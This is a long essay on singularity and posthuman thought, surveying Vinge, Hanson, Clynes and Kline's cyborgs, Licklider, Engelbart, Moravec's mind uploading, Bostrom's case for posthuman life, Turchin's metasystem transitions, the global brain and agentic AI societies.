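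Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and sciences of the mind, so they can understand even a much more capable mind in outline. They can also work in groups, which already understand things that no single member does.

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people will probably create the first superintelligence and can therefore influence its values. Someone who knew those values could predict a good deal about what it would do. He also pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well.

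The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that a prediction can be useful without being certain, if it shows that some futures are more likely than others. Physics and computer science also rule some out. For example, a superhuman machine will probably not send signals faster than light. In the later discussion, Hal Finney (1998) extended the goldfish comparison to ants and argued that it still did not support Vinge, because even ants can successfully predict some aspects of human behaviour.

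Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and defended a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing, much as a person with extraordinarily good intuition does.

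Hanson accepted the milder claim but thought it left little of the original idea. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." This is a little unfair, because a loss of understanding is different from a big change. But past advances were also hard to understand beforehand, so anyone making the milder claim needs to explain what would be new.

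One such account comes from *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. MIRI argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. People in 1517 could still have guessed that their descendants would want cool houses in summer, even though they could not have imagined how to cool them.

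Vinge (2007) used stronger wording in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He called events beyond the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" and added that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

### Forecasting an unpredictable event

Vinge can consistently predict when superhuman minds will arrive while claiming that what they will do is unpredictable. Samuel might have forecast that his checkers program would soon beat him without knowing which moves it would play. If he could have predicted every move, he could have played as well as the program.

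But Samuel could foresee the result only because he knew that the program's goal was to win. If nobody knows a machine's goals, even the result is uncertain. How well people can predict events after the singularity therefore depends partly on whether they know the new minds' goals, not only on how intelligent those minds are.

The strongest version of Vinge's claim, that nothing beyond the singularity can be foreseen, contradicts much of his own paper, which says that progress there would be faster and that minds would merge and live indefinitely. In 1998 he wrote that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. He thought such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" during a soft takeoff.

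Ignorance does not make a dramatic outcome more likely than a dull one. If people really cannot know what superhuman minds will do, those minds might transform the galaxy or lose interest in it. Vinge expects a great change because of his claim about causes, which does not depend on the future being unpredictable. The unpredictability is at most a consequence of that claim.

Hanson later wrote an article on the economics of a singularity, which he expected to be at least as dramatic a break as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson reports that Vinge praised the article's "spectacular insights" but said that weirdness leaked into the later part. This suggests that Vinge accepted in practice that some forecasts can reach past the singularity, though they become less reliable the further they go.

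### If the machines never wake

Vinge always accepted that the singularity might not happen. In 1993 his main example was a slowdown in hardware. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, engineers might be unable to automate the design work that each new generation of chips requires. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969, though he granted that transhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

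By 2003 Vinge considered software the strongest objection. Engineers might have all the computing power they needed and still fail to organise it into a mind. He summed this up in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds one unit of software effectiveness, thirty yearly doublings, which multiply the hardware by about a billion, would add only three units. Vinge did not claim the law was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

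In the 2007 talk he described how this failure might spread. Larger and larger software projects collapse, so customers stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use. Manufacturers slow down before reaching any physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it depended on new computers. Each failure leads to another through positive feedback. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was. According to his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), simple structures such as memory chips would probably keep improving, while programmers would have to choose between searching through old software and rewriting what already existed.

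He then sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. In the first, countries return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and may destroy civilisation. In the second, a golden age, population falls peacefully and everyone eventually enjoys a high standard of living. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space to improve humanity's chances. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future if no catastrophe came first.

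Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his predicted window. One of his signs of the singularity has clearly appeared. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers kept to deterministic software engineering. If the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic methods modelled on biology, he would expect the singularity, and he thought such systems might be in use within ten or fifteen years. Artificial neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. The leading AI systems of 2026 are networks that engineers train on examples rather than program rule by rule, and they can give different answers to the same question.

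Vinge's forecast about jobs has come true only in part. Automation has reached higher-level work, such as programming, but the general and lasting unemployment he expected has not followed so far. His remark about the eighteen-month lead is hard to check because nobody has a good measure of how fast ideas become commonplace.

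## The posthuman as a remade human being

In the best future Vinge could imagine, humans became their own successors. The engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline, who worked at a New York hospital, had proposed a first step in 1960, adapting the human body for space.

### The cyborg

Astronauts survive by taking a small piece of the earth's environment with them. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, compared them to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water, and warned that "the bubble all too easily bursts." In their analogy, a clever fish trained in biochemistry and engineering would instead build a device that let it breathe air. Clynes and Kline likewise wanted astronauts to change their bodies, without altering their heredity.

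In "Cyborgs and Space" (1960), Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg", from "cybernetic organism", for an organism with added parts that extend its homeostasis and so adapt it to a new environment. The parts must work without the wearer's attention, as the body's own controls do. A diver with an air tank is not a cyborg, because he has to watch the gauge. Clynes and Kline argued that an astronaut who had to keep making adjustments to stay alive would become a slave to the machine, whereas a cyborg would be free to explore, create, think and feel.

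Their main example was a capsule, developed by S. Rose, that uses osmotic pressure to inject a drug slowly from inside the body. Existing capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Experimenters had implanted a 15-gram version under the skin of rats. For the 220-gram rat in the paper's photograph, this was like a 70-kilogram person carrying an implant of nearly 5 kilograms.

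The capsule alone has no feedback, since it goes on injecting whatever happens to the patient. Clynes and Kline proposed to add a sensor and a controller:

1. The sensor measures blood pressure.
2. The controller compares it with a reference value chosen for conditions in space.
3. The difference determines how much of a drug the capsule releases to raise or lower the pressure.
4. The sensor measures the pressure again.

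This works like a thermostat for blood pressure, and engineers could have built something like it at the time. But Clynes and Kline admitted that someone would first have to find out the best blood pressure for space.

Some of their proposals were much bolder. A fuel cell running in reverse would split carbon dioxide and return the oxygen to the blood, so the astronaut would not need to breathe. A shunt would send fluid from the ureters back into the veins once it was clean. An astronaut uses about 10 pounds of oxygen, food and fluid a day, or 3,650 pounds a year. To reduce this on long flights, he would spend most of the time chilled and asleep.

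The mind was harder to regulate. An astronaut who became psychotic might deny that anything was wrong and refuse medication, and Clynes and Kline conceded that nobody could yet design a complete automatic control for this. They wanted a crewmate or a controller on earth to be able to trigger an injection, so a device meant to free the astronaut would also let someone else decide what entered his blood.

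Astronauts still travel in a sealed, Earth-like environment, and medicine has made more use of Clynes and Kline's idea than spaceflight has. Automated insulin systems, which American regulators first approved in 2016, measure glucose every few minutes and adjust the dose, although most wearers still have to enter their meals. These systems restore a normal level in people who are ill, whereas Clynes and Kline wanted to set new levels for the bodily functions of healthy people, a much larger step towards a remade human being.

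### Partners and tools

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to improve thinking without altering the body. In 1957 he kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. To compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting them to a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed giving such work to computers. He had studied only himself, and he hoped he was not typical.

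His figure also implies a limit to what such help can achieve. If a computer did the whole 85 per cent instantly, the other 15 per cent would still take as long as before, so he would finish his work about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15). A faster computer could not improve on that, so any further gain would require the person to think faster or the machine to do some of the thinking.

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two different organisms living in close partnership, as when an insect pollinates a fig tree and its larva feeds there. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers tested the hypotheses against data, calculated and drew graphs. The exchange had to be fast. He imagined a commander who formulates his problem today, sees a programmer tomorrow and gets a 20-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over.

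Licklider did not expect this partnership to last forever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much important military thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years should be the most creative in human history. His comparison with the fig tree and the insect fits only this interim period, because the tree always depends on the insect.

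In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force, Engelbart credits Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier". Engelbart had at first rejected the term because he hoped only to match human intelligence better to its problems, not to increase it. He changed his mind when he concluded that intelligence depends on how a person's abilities are organised. A person thinks with the help of language, tools and methods, and needs training in all of them. Improving any of these makes the whole system more intelligent, even if the brain stays the same.

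To show how much depends on tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He argued that people who had only such pencils would have kept different records, built a different society and experimented less with complicated ideas. His goal, unlike Ashby's, included helping the person with the problem understand faster and better, as he explained in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963).

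Engelbart also recommended that the researchers who built the new tools be the first to use them, so that each improvement would help with the next. This resembles Good's loop of machines designing machines, except that people take part in it. As long as people do an essential part of the work in each round, they limit the loop's speed.

### Moving out of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, thought that people could keep up with machines only by leaving their brains behind. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that a genetically improved human would still consist of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure. Its neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second, compared with billions of times for computer components. Moravec called such a superhuman "a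 second-rate kind of robot". He thought that transplanting a brain into a robot body would not help either, because the brain's intelligence would remain fixed.

He therefore described an operation to move the mind into a computer. It replaces the brain layer by layer, not neuron by neuron as a short description might suggest:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and scans the first few millimetres of the brain with instruments in its hand.
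2. It writes a program that models the top layer and runs it on a nearby computer, with the same inputs that the tissue receives.
3. The patient and the surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. Electrodes now override the tissue's signals with those of the program. When the patient releases the button, the tissue takes over again.
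5. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and goes on to the next.
6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws its hand and the old body dies. The program wakes up in a new body.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec describes another version, in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would take about 27 years.

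The button lets a nervous patient go back, but it does not settle whether the mind in the machine would be the same person. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue, the patient will have nothing unusual to report, whatever else may have changed. The British physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books under the title *Matter Over Mind* (1990), found the passage horrific, though he thought Moravec had evidently meant it to be reassuring.

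Moravec also estimated how powerful the computer would have to be. The retina sends the brain about a million results, ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a multiplier of 10,000 as a compromise between the two, which gives ten trillion instructions per second, a thousandth of Kurzweil's later figure. He expected personal computers to reach this speed in about forty years. The hardware arrived sooner than that, as graphics processors for home computers passed ten trillion arithmetic operations per second before 2020. Nobody can yet write the surgeon's program for even one layer of a human brain.

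Current brain-computer interfaces record from a tiny part of the brain and help people with paralysis to speak or use a computer. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes, and reported 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that 256 electrodes let a man with the nerve disease ALS communicate at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If an English letter carries about one bit, as Shannon estimated, 32 words a minute is roughly 3 bits per second, while Vinge had hoped for a link of 100 bits per second. People ordinarily speak at about 150 words a minute, so these devices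 restore part of a lost ability and do not yet exceed what healthy people can do.

### A posthuman life

Transhumanists needed a reason to want more than restored health. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, begins with a definition. A posthuman is a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can attain without new technology. It must be a general capacity of one of these kinds:

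- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention as well as the ability to appreciate such things as music and humour;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives, though not necessarily all, would be very good, and that becoming posthuman in some way could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether the change is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still oppose every actual enhancement project.

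Bostrom tries to show that his conclusion follows from what people already value. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $700 for a job that will probably kill one of them. That comes to $7 million for one death, the median estimate he cites for American workers in their prime. In one survey, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said reaching 100 would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, exercise and no smoking. Bostrom suspects that people name a modest age because they expect their last years to be unhealthy. He is probably right, but we can infer little from an interest in reaching 100 about whether people would want to reach 500.

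Bostrom also asks readers to imagine going through the change themselves. At first your knee stops hurting, you concentrate better and you hear more in music. You give up television to play in a jazz band. On your 170th birthday you feel stronger than ever, and you talk with friends in a language that can express thoughts no present human can have. No single step looks like a loss. The story is persuasive partly because Bostrom makes his posthuman kind as well as clever. In an early stage, though, the improved person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who talk about more serious things. Bostrom does not count the old friends' loss because he measures how good a life is for the person who lives it.

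In his essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that people may be as unable to imagine posthuman life as chimpanzees are to imagine human life. This makes it harder both to dismiss such a life as empty and to be sure that it would be good. The uncertainty doesn't defeat his argument, because he claims only that posthuman life could be good.

Bostrom's argument and Moravec's operation together make a strong case for people becoming their own successors. A sensible patient might accept each change, and can stop after any of them. The person at the end remembers being the person at the beginning, and no one has to be replaced by someone else. The case depends on the changes becoming available gradually, and on other people and machines leaving the patient free to refuse them.

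### Equal rights among unequal beings

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, author of *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), objected that enhancing some people would threaten the equal rights of everybody else. He argued that people differ greatly in strength, beauty and intelligence but have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than these differences. Transhumanists propose to change that essence. If some people made themselves superior, they might claim superior rights, and those who could not afford to follow would have lost the basis for claiming equal ones. In 2004 he called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea.

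Bostrom answered him in *Transhumanism* (2004) and more fully in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He denied that equal rights need an unchanging human essence. Western societies have extended full rights to many people they once excluded, and they could do the same for posthumans. He places dignity in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin", as quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*. He counts technology and society as part of human nature, which has therefore been changing all along.

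This is a good answer to the claim that a remade person would lack dignity. But if dignity depends on what a being is and can become, a being that can become more might seem to have more dignity. Bostrom can avoid this conclusion by treating dignity as a threshold. Everyone who passes it has the same rights, just as adults' votes count equally however well they understand politics.

Fukuyama's practical worry is harder to answer, because a threshold protects the weak only if the strong respect it. Existing inequalities are limited, since even the cleverest person can be outvoted, arrested or outwitted by a group of ordinary people. Bostrom's 2008 paper assumes equal moral status and leaves social conflict aside, so it does not address this worry.

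Although Moravec welcomed the posthuman future, his *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) supports Fukuyama on this point. He feared that transformed humans of unlimited power might trample the planet, even by accident. He would let people on earth improve their health, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further would have to leave the earth and give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, police protection and a publicly funded income. In return these "ex-humans" would receive enough money to settle in space, where they could do as they liked. Perhaps one copy of the person could stay behind, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

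### Survivors or heirs

Moravec wanted people to have the operation because he expected machines to overtake them anyway. In *Mind Children*, he looks forward to a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will no longer be needed. He regarded the machines as humanity's children and thought this a happy outcome. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

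Parents may be glad that their children will outlive them, but leaving a successor is not the same as surviving. Moravec knew the difference, since he wrote that he would be disappointed to watch his artificial progeny explore the universe without him. Yet in 1994 he also wrote that whether humanity had produced a worthy successor or transformed itself would depend on one's point of view.

Moravec's operation requires a robot that can model living brain tissue as it works and a computer equal to a human mind. Machines about as capable as people would therefore probably exist before any patient could have the operation, and more of them could be built without brain surgery.

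Transferred minds might not remain themselves for long. Moravec expected such a mind to run a thousand times faster, so that a month would feel like 83 years. It would soon need a longer attention span and a larger memory. It could also exchange memories and skills with other minds, and the temptation would be overwhelming because other minds would often have better ones. In the long run, Moravec wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Competition in space would also push minds to change. He thought an ex-human who failed to keep up with the neighbours would probably be eaten by another being, which would use its materials and useful thoughts.

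Bostrom's definition covers both people who become posthuman and machines that succeed them, because a machine with no human past could also have posthuman cognition. Only his claim that becoming posthuman could be good for us requires someone now alive to survive the change. His account of dignity is similarly broad. If a being's origin does not matter, a machine heir with the right capacities has as much dignity as a remade person. Moravec, by contrast, had few qualms about denying the vote to robots on earth, even superior ones, as long as engineers built them to enjoy their role.

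In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson argued that people should leave their artificial descendants free to adapt and to choose what they become. Others confuse creating descendants with uploading oneself, which does not produce a child. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner at which, according to a guest, the host said that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

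The American critic Adam Kirsch, in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), grouped transhumanists with antihumanists, who would welcome the end of humanity for the sake of the rest of nature. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, rejects this grouping as a "false symmetry". He is right about Bostrom's argument, which concerns the good of people now alive. Kirsch's comparison is fairer to Moravec's forecast of humanity's heirs, in which the human race disappears whether or not any particular person has moved into a machine.

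## The posthuman as a larger system of people and machines

Moravec thought that leaving the body would lead minds in computers to trade memories until each remembered mostly other people's lives. Valentin Turchin saw the joining of people as the main change, and he expected the next step in evolution to produce a system with people as its parts.

### The metasystem transition

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin finds the same kind of step throughout the history of life. At any stage, an organism has some part that controls the rest. That part multiplies, and a new part forms that controls all the copies. Turchin calls the result a metasystem and the step a metasystem transition. The organism can then vary an activity that was previously fixed or determined by its surroundings.

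The new controller begins to form while there are still only a few copies, because trial and error could not produce a controller for many copies all at once. After that, extra copies become useful and their number grows quickly. Turchin calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. His example is the human cortex, which expanded after our ancestors gained control over how they connected ideas, because a larger memory had become useful.

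Turchin and Joslyn (1993) summarize the steps from movement to culture in six formulas, such as "control of position = movement". Cliff Joslyn is an American systems theorist who became Turchin's main collaborator. The table adds an example for each step.

| What comes under control | New ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A cell with flagella swims instead of drifting |
| Movement | Irritability, or simple reflex | The cell moves when something outside stimulates it |
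| Irritability | Complex reflex | A nerve net makes the response depend on the animal's goal as well as the stimulus |
| Reflex | Associating | A dog learns to salivate at a whistle that has accompanied food |
| Associating | Thinking | A person with no hammer drives a nail with a bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | People share a language and build on what earlier generations knew |

The step to thinking is the easiest to test against behaviour. A dog knows that it can drag a bench, and if someone puts the bench beside a fence, the dog will use it to jump over. But Turchin claims that an untrained dog will not drag the bench there itself, because nothing in its experience has connected the two facts. A person can imagine combining them and judge the result before moving the bench.

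Turchin illustrates culture with a scout who watches enemies enter and leave a cave. The scout can keep count in his head if three go in and two come out, but if 25 go in and 13 come out, he needs fingers, pebbles or numbers. Turchin concludes that language continues the work of the brain outside the skull. Since everybody uses and improves the same language, it extends all their brains at once. He calls society a "super-being" whose body consists of people and the things they have made, with language as its nervous system. An anthill is also a metasystem, but he considers it a blind alley because ants combine their labour without combining models of the world.

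The last rung of Turchin's ladder is weaker than the others. On the rungs up to thinking, the controller is inside one animal and acts on that animal's behaviour. Language and custom influence thought, but Turchin does not identify a part of society that varies people's thoughts and selects among them, as a brain does with its associations. He says that individuals do all the creating. Oddly, he also models the joining of people on the joining of cells into bodies, yet he leaves the joining of cells off the ladder because he found that it changed the structure of living things without adding a function he could put in a formula.

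### Stairs and ceilings

Turchin also explains why progress can suddenly speed up. He compares it to a small child at the bottom of a giant staircase, who cannot climb at all until big enough to climb one step, and can then climb them all. Turchin thinks toolmaking worked this way, because someone who has made a tool to shape wood can make a second tool to improve the first, then a third to improve the second. Much later, engines began to power tools, and automatic controls are now taking over the engines. This resembles Good's loop of machines that design machines, but in Turchin's account people still drive it.

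Turchin expected the acceleration to end eventually. He reports that the number of scientists was doubling every 15 years in Western Europe, every 10 in the United States and every 7 in the Soviet Union. Scientists still made up at most 1 per cent of workers in advanced countries, and he had read that a share above 25 per cent was improbable. At the American rate, and with a constant population, the share would rise from 1 to 25 per cent in about 46 years, so this kind of growth was unlikely to last longer than that.

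### The Cybernetic Manifesto

In 1977 Turchin had no doubt that people would one day connect their nervous systems directly. He thought the most likely result was a merged consciousness that could live forever. But he saw no way for anyone then alive to survive in it, and remarked that people, like the apes they evolved from, were not worth resurrecting.

By October 1989 he had changed his mind. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, he and Joslyn distinguish the immortality of the soul, which they think science has made harder to believe in, from the "creative" immortality of people whose work outlives them. They add a third kind, cybernetic immortality. A human being is an organisation of matter, they argue, and this organisation might survive a partial or even complete change of material. They argue from evolution that this is desirable. Natural selection tests genes by building bodies, so old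 bodies have to make room for new ones. In cultural evolution, however, new ideas come from the brain, and its death only wastes what it has learned.

Turchin and Joslyn expected individuals to reach this immortality by physically joining into "human super-beings" with connected nervous systems. The members would go on changing, perhaps until they were as different from us as we are from viruses. Turchin and Joslyn thought the "defining principle" of a person would probably stay fixed, but they did not say what it was, so it is hard to tell whether the person would survive these changes or gradually be replaced.

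Joining was to be voluntary, and they guessed that only a small part of humanity would choose it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the super-beings that would control the universe. The choice would not be very free, since anyone who declined would give up all influence over what happened next.

Principia Cybernetica, the project that Turchin and Joslyn founded to develop these ideas, was itself an attempt at collective thinking. They planned a philosophical system written by many authors and connected by hypertext links. When Joslyn posted the Manifesto to an electronic mailing list in 1989, its tone started a heated argument. The Manifesto also attracted Francis Heylighen, a physicist and cognitive scientist at the Free University of Brussels, who became the third editor in 1990. In July 1993 the project opened the first web server in Belgium.

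The three editors later suggested a route to immortality that needs no surgery. In *Cybernetic Immortality* they imagine a computer that works with someone so closely that it can anticipate every reaction and desire. When the person dies, the computer carries on "as if nothing had happened". But prediction alone cannot make the person survive, since a widow who can predict everything her husband would have said has not become him. In *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, the editors also left open whether the outcome would be one being or a society of beings.

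### The global brain

Heylighen shifted the project from wired nervous systems to a network that already existed. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* uses "global brain" for the collectively intelligent network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. No one is in charge of it. Vinge had listed a network that "wakes up" as one route to the singularity, but Heylighen's global brain can solve problems without waking up.

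To work like a brain, the web needs to learn, and *World Wide Web as Super Brain* (1996) proposes that it do so as brains are thought to, by strengthening the links that people use most. In the mid-1990s, Heylighen and his assistant Johan Bollen tested this on a network of 150 common English nouns. Whenever users went from one word to another, the program strengthened that link and, by a smaller amount, the link back. If they then went on to a third word, it also strengthened a direct link from the first word to the third, which created shortcuts for frequently used routes.

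PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* summarises a later version, in which problems and opportunities travel as "challenges" from one person or device to another. A link gains weight whenever somebody benefits from what came along it. Suppose I send my questions to two acquaintances equally often, over links of weight 1, and each useful answer adds 1. After eight useful answers from one acquaintance and none from the other, the weights are 9 and 1. If questions flow in proportion to the weights, nine in ten now go to the person who can answer them, without anyone having organised this.

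By the same arithmetic, if both acquaintances are equally good and my first question happens to go to one of them, that link rises to 2 and attracts two thirds of my later questions. A network that strengthens popular links can therefore favor one only because it was used first. Its results also depend on how it measures benefit. A site that counts clicks will promote what people click on, even if it doesn't benefit them, which is the same problem as in the Monkey's Paw.

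Heylighen (1997) expects something like a singularity. He noted several trends that seemed to be heading for infinite speed sometime in the first half of this century. He expects a transition to a new kind of development, after which the old curve no longer applies, rather than anything becoming infinite. Communication speed shows how this can happen. Cutting the time a message takes to cross an ocean from six weeks to one second makes it more than three million times faster. Removing the last second would be an infinite gain mathematically, but someone writing a letter would hardly notice it.

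In *The Future of Humanity*, Heylighen and Joslyn (1992) connect the acceleration to Turchin's law of branching growth. They suggest that thinking is multiplying so fast because a level above it has begun to form. This infers the cause from the effect. A new controller may cause rapid growth in the level below it, but rapid growth has many other causes. The human population also grew hyperbolically, until families became smaller.

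### Whose goals, and whose freedom?

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made the comparison of society with an organism famous in the nineteenth century, but he also saw where it breaks down. An animal's feeling is concentrated in one small part of its body, while in a society each member feels and there is no common seat of feeling. Spencer concluded that society exists for the good of its members and not the reverse. A cybernetic form of this objection is that humanity has no agreed level to which anything could return it, whereas a thermostat has a setting and a body has a normal temperature.

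Supporters of the global brain can answer that nobody has found a master cell in the human brain either. This is a good answer if they claim only that networks solve problems, as markets do when they set prices without having desires. But it doesn't support the Manifesto's promise of immortality, because a person survives in a super-being only if some point of view in it is still theirs.

Turchin took the danger to freedom seriously, and had lost his home in the Soviet Union because he opposed totalitarianism. He granted that a vulgar version of his theory could easily lead to a fascist type of state, but denied that this made the theory false. He argued mainly that integration need not suppress the individual, because cells in a body still feed and divide. He saw the creative act as the equivalent function in a person, so a healthy society would have to preserve it.

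His own account of cells suggests otherwise. In the chapter on metasystem transitions, he writes that the parts of a new whole specialise and lose their capacity for other activities. Most mature nerve cells never divide again, and cells that divide uncontrollably are cancerous. His last chapter contains a better safeguard, as he asks for guarantees that no level of control will ever be final. He compares evolution to a labyrinth in which people should mark each turning so that they can go back. He admits that he does not know whether such guarantees are possible.

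Heylighen is more relaxed, predicting in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) that hierarchies will decline and individuals will become more autonomous, even as the network binds them more tightly. The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier was much less trusting. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he attacked beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", which he thought could change human life more than any earlier ideology because its believers build powerful technologies. In a 2006 essay, "Digital Maoism", he argued that crowds do well at questions with simple, checkable answers, such as what an ox weighs or what a share should cost, but badly when they have to frame the questions themselves. This limit matters for the global brain, because its admirers want it to frame questions as well as answer them.

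Some philosophers question whether losing one's separateness would be bad. In an article whose abstract appears on organism.earth, John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue that a "hivemind society" is plausible enough to take seriously and could be a desirable way to live. Even if they are right, people who joined one would need a way to leave.

### Lem's rival forecast

Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, knew cybernetics well and used it to imagine a less comforting future. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he started from the problem, which Turchin would later describe, that science grows exponentially but the supply of people to do it cannot. Turchin proposed expressing science in a completely formal language, so that machines could take over the routine work and people could move up to the work that was still creative. Lem considered having machines make the discoveries as well.

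Lem called this information farming. He thought people might breed theories as farmers breed cattle, without designing them. A machine would grow many rival structures from observations, discard those that failed to match the world, and vary the survivors. The result would make correct predictions but might be far too complicated for anyone to read. Lem's model was the fertilised egg, which contains what is needed to build an animal but no explanation of how to do it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold comes fairly close. Since 2020 it has predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but it gives biologists no readable theory of folding.

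People already use devices they cannot explain, including their own brains. Lem was more worried about letting such a machine regulate society, because nobody could check whether a sacrifice it required was for their benefit. Heylighen promised in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that the network would give its users the whole of human knowledge "in a simple and intuitive way", but in Lem's view some knowledge may have no simple form.

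The last part of Lem's book concerns autoevolution, in which a species redesigns itself. Engineers might begin by removing diseases and the many makeshift solutions that natural selection has left in the body, then go on to redesign the body and the brain. Lem saw no obvious place to stop, because our ideas of a good body come from the one we have and would change along with it. In a 1971 story he imagined a planet whose inhabitants had gained complete control over their form, and whose history had become a series of grotesque fashions and decrees. Unlike Turchin, who believed that evolution points towards higher levels of control and that people should follow it, Lem thought that evolution's methods were worth copying but that people could not learn from it how to use them.

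### Societies of agents

The newest version of the larger system replaces web links with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can communicate with one another. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that life and intelligence both grow when simpler things combine. He describes an experiment in which a computer repeatedly joined two short programs of random code, ran them as one and split them again. After many rounds, programs that copied themselves appeared, although nobody had written any. This is good evidence that joining programs can produce replication, but programs that copy themselves are still far from being minds.

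Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the idea to the singularity in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the usual picture of a single machine raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units rather than upgrading the individual brain. In one of their examples, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding the economy he helped to run, and the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. The paper's first example, the finding that primate intelligence rose with group size, fits less well because the research behind it linked larger groups to a larger neocortex, which is an upgrade to the individual brain.

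Their main evidence comes from the reasoning of individual models. In an experiment with colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas examined systems such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that this reasoning often reads like an argument among several people who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models rewarded only for correct answers also shifted towards this style.

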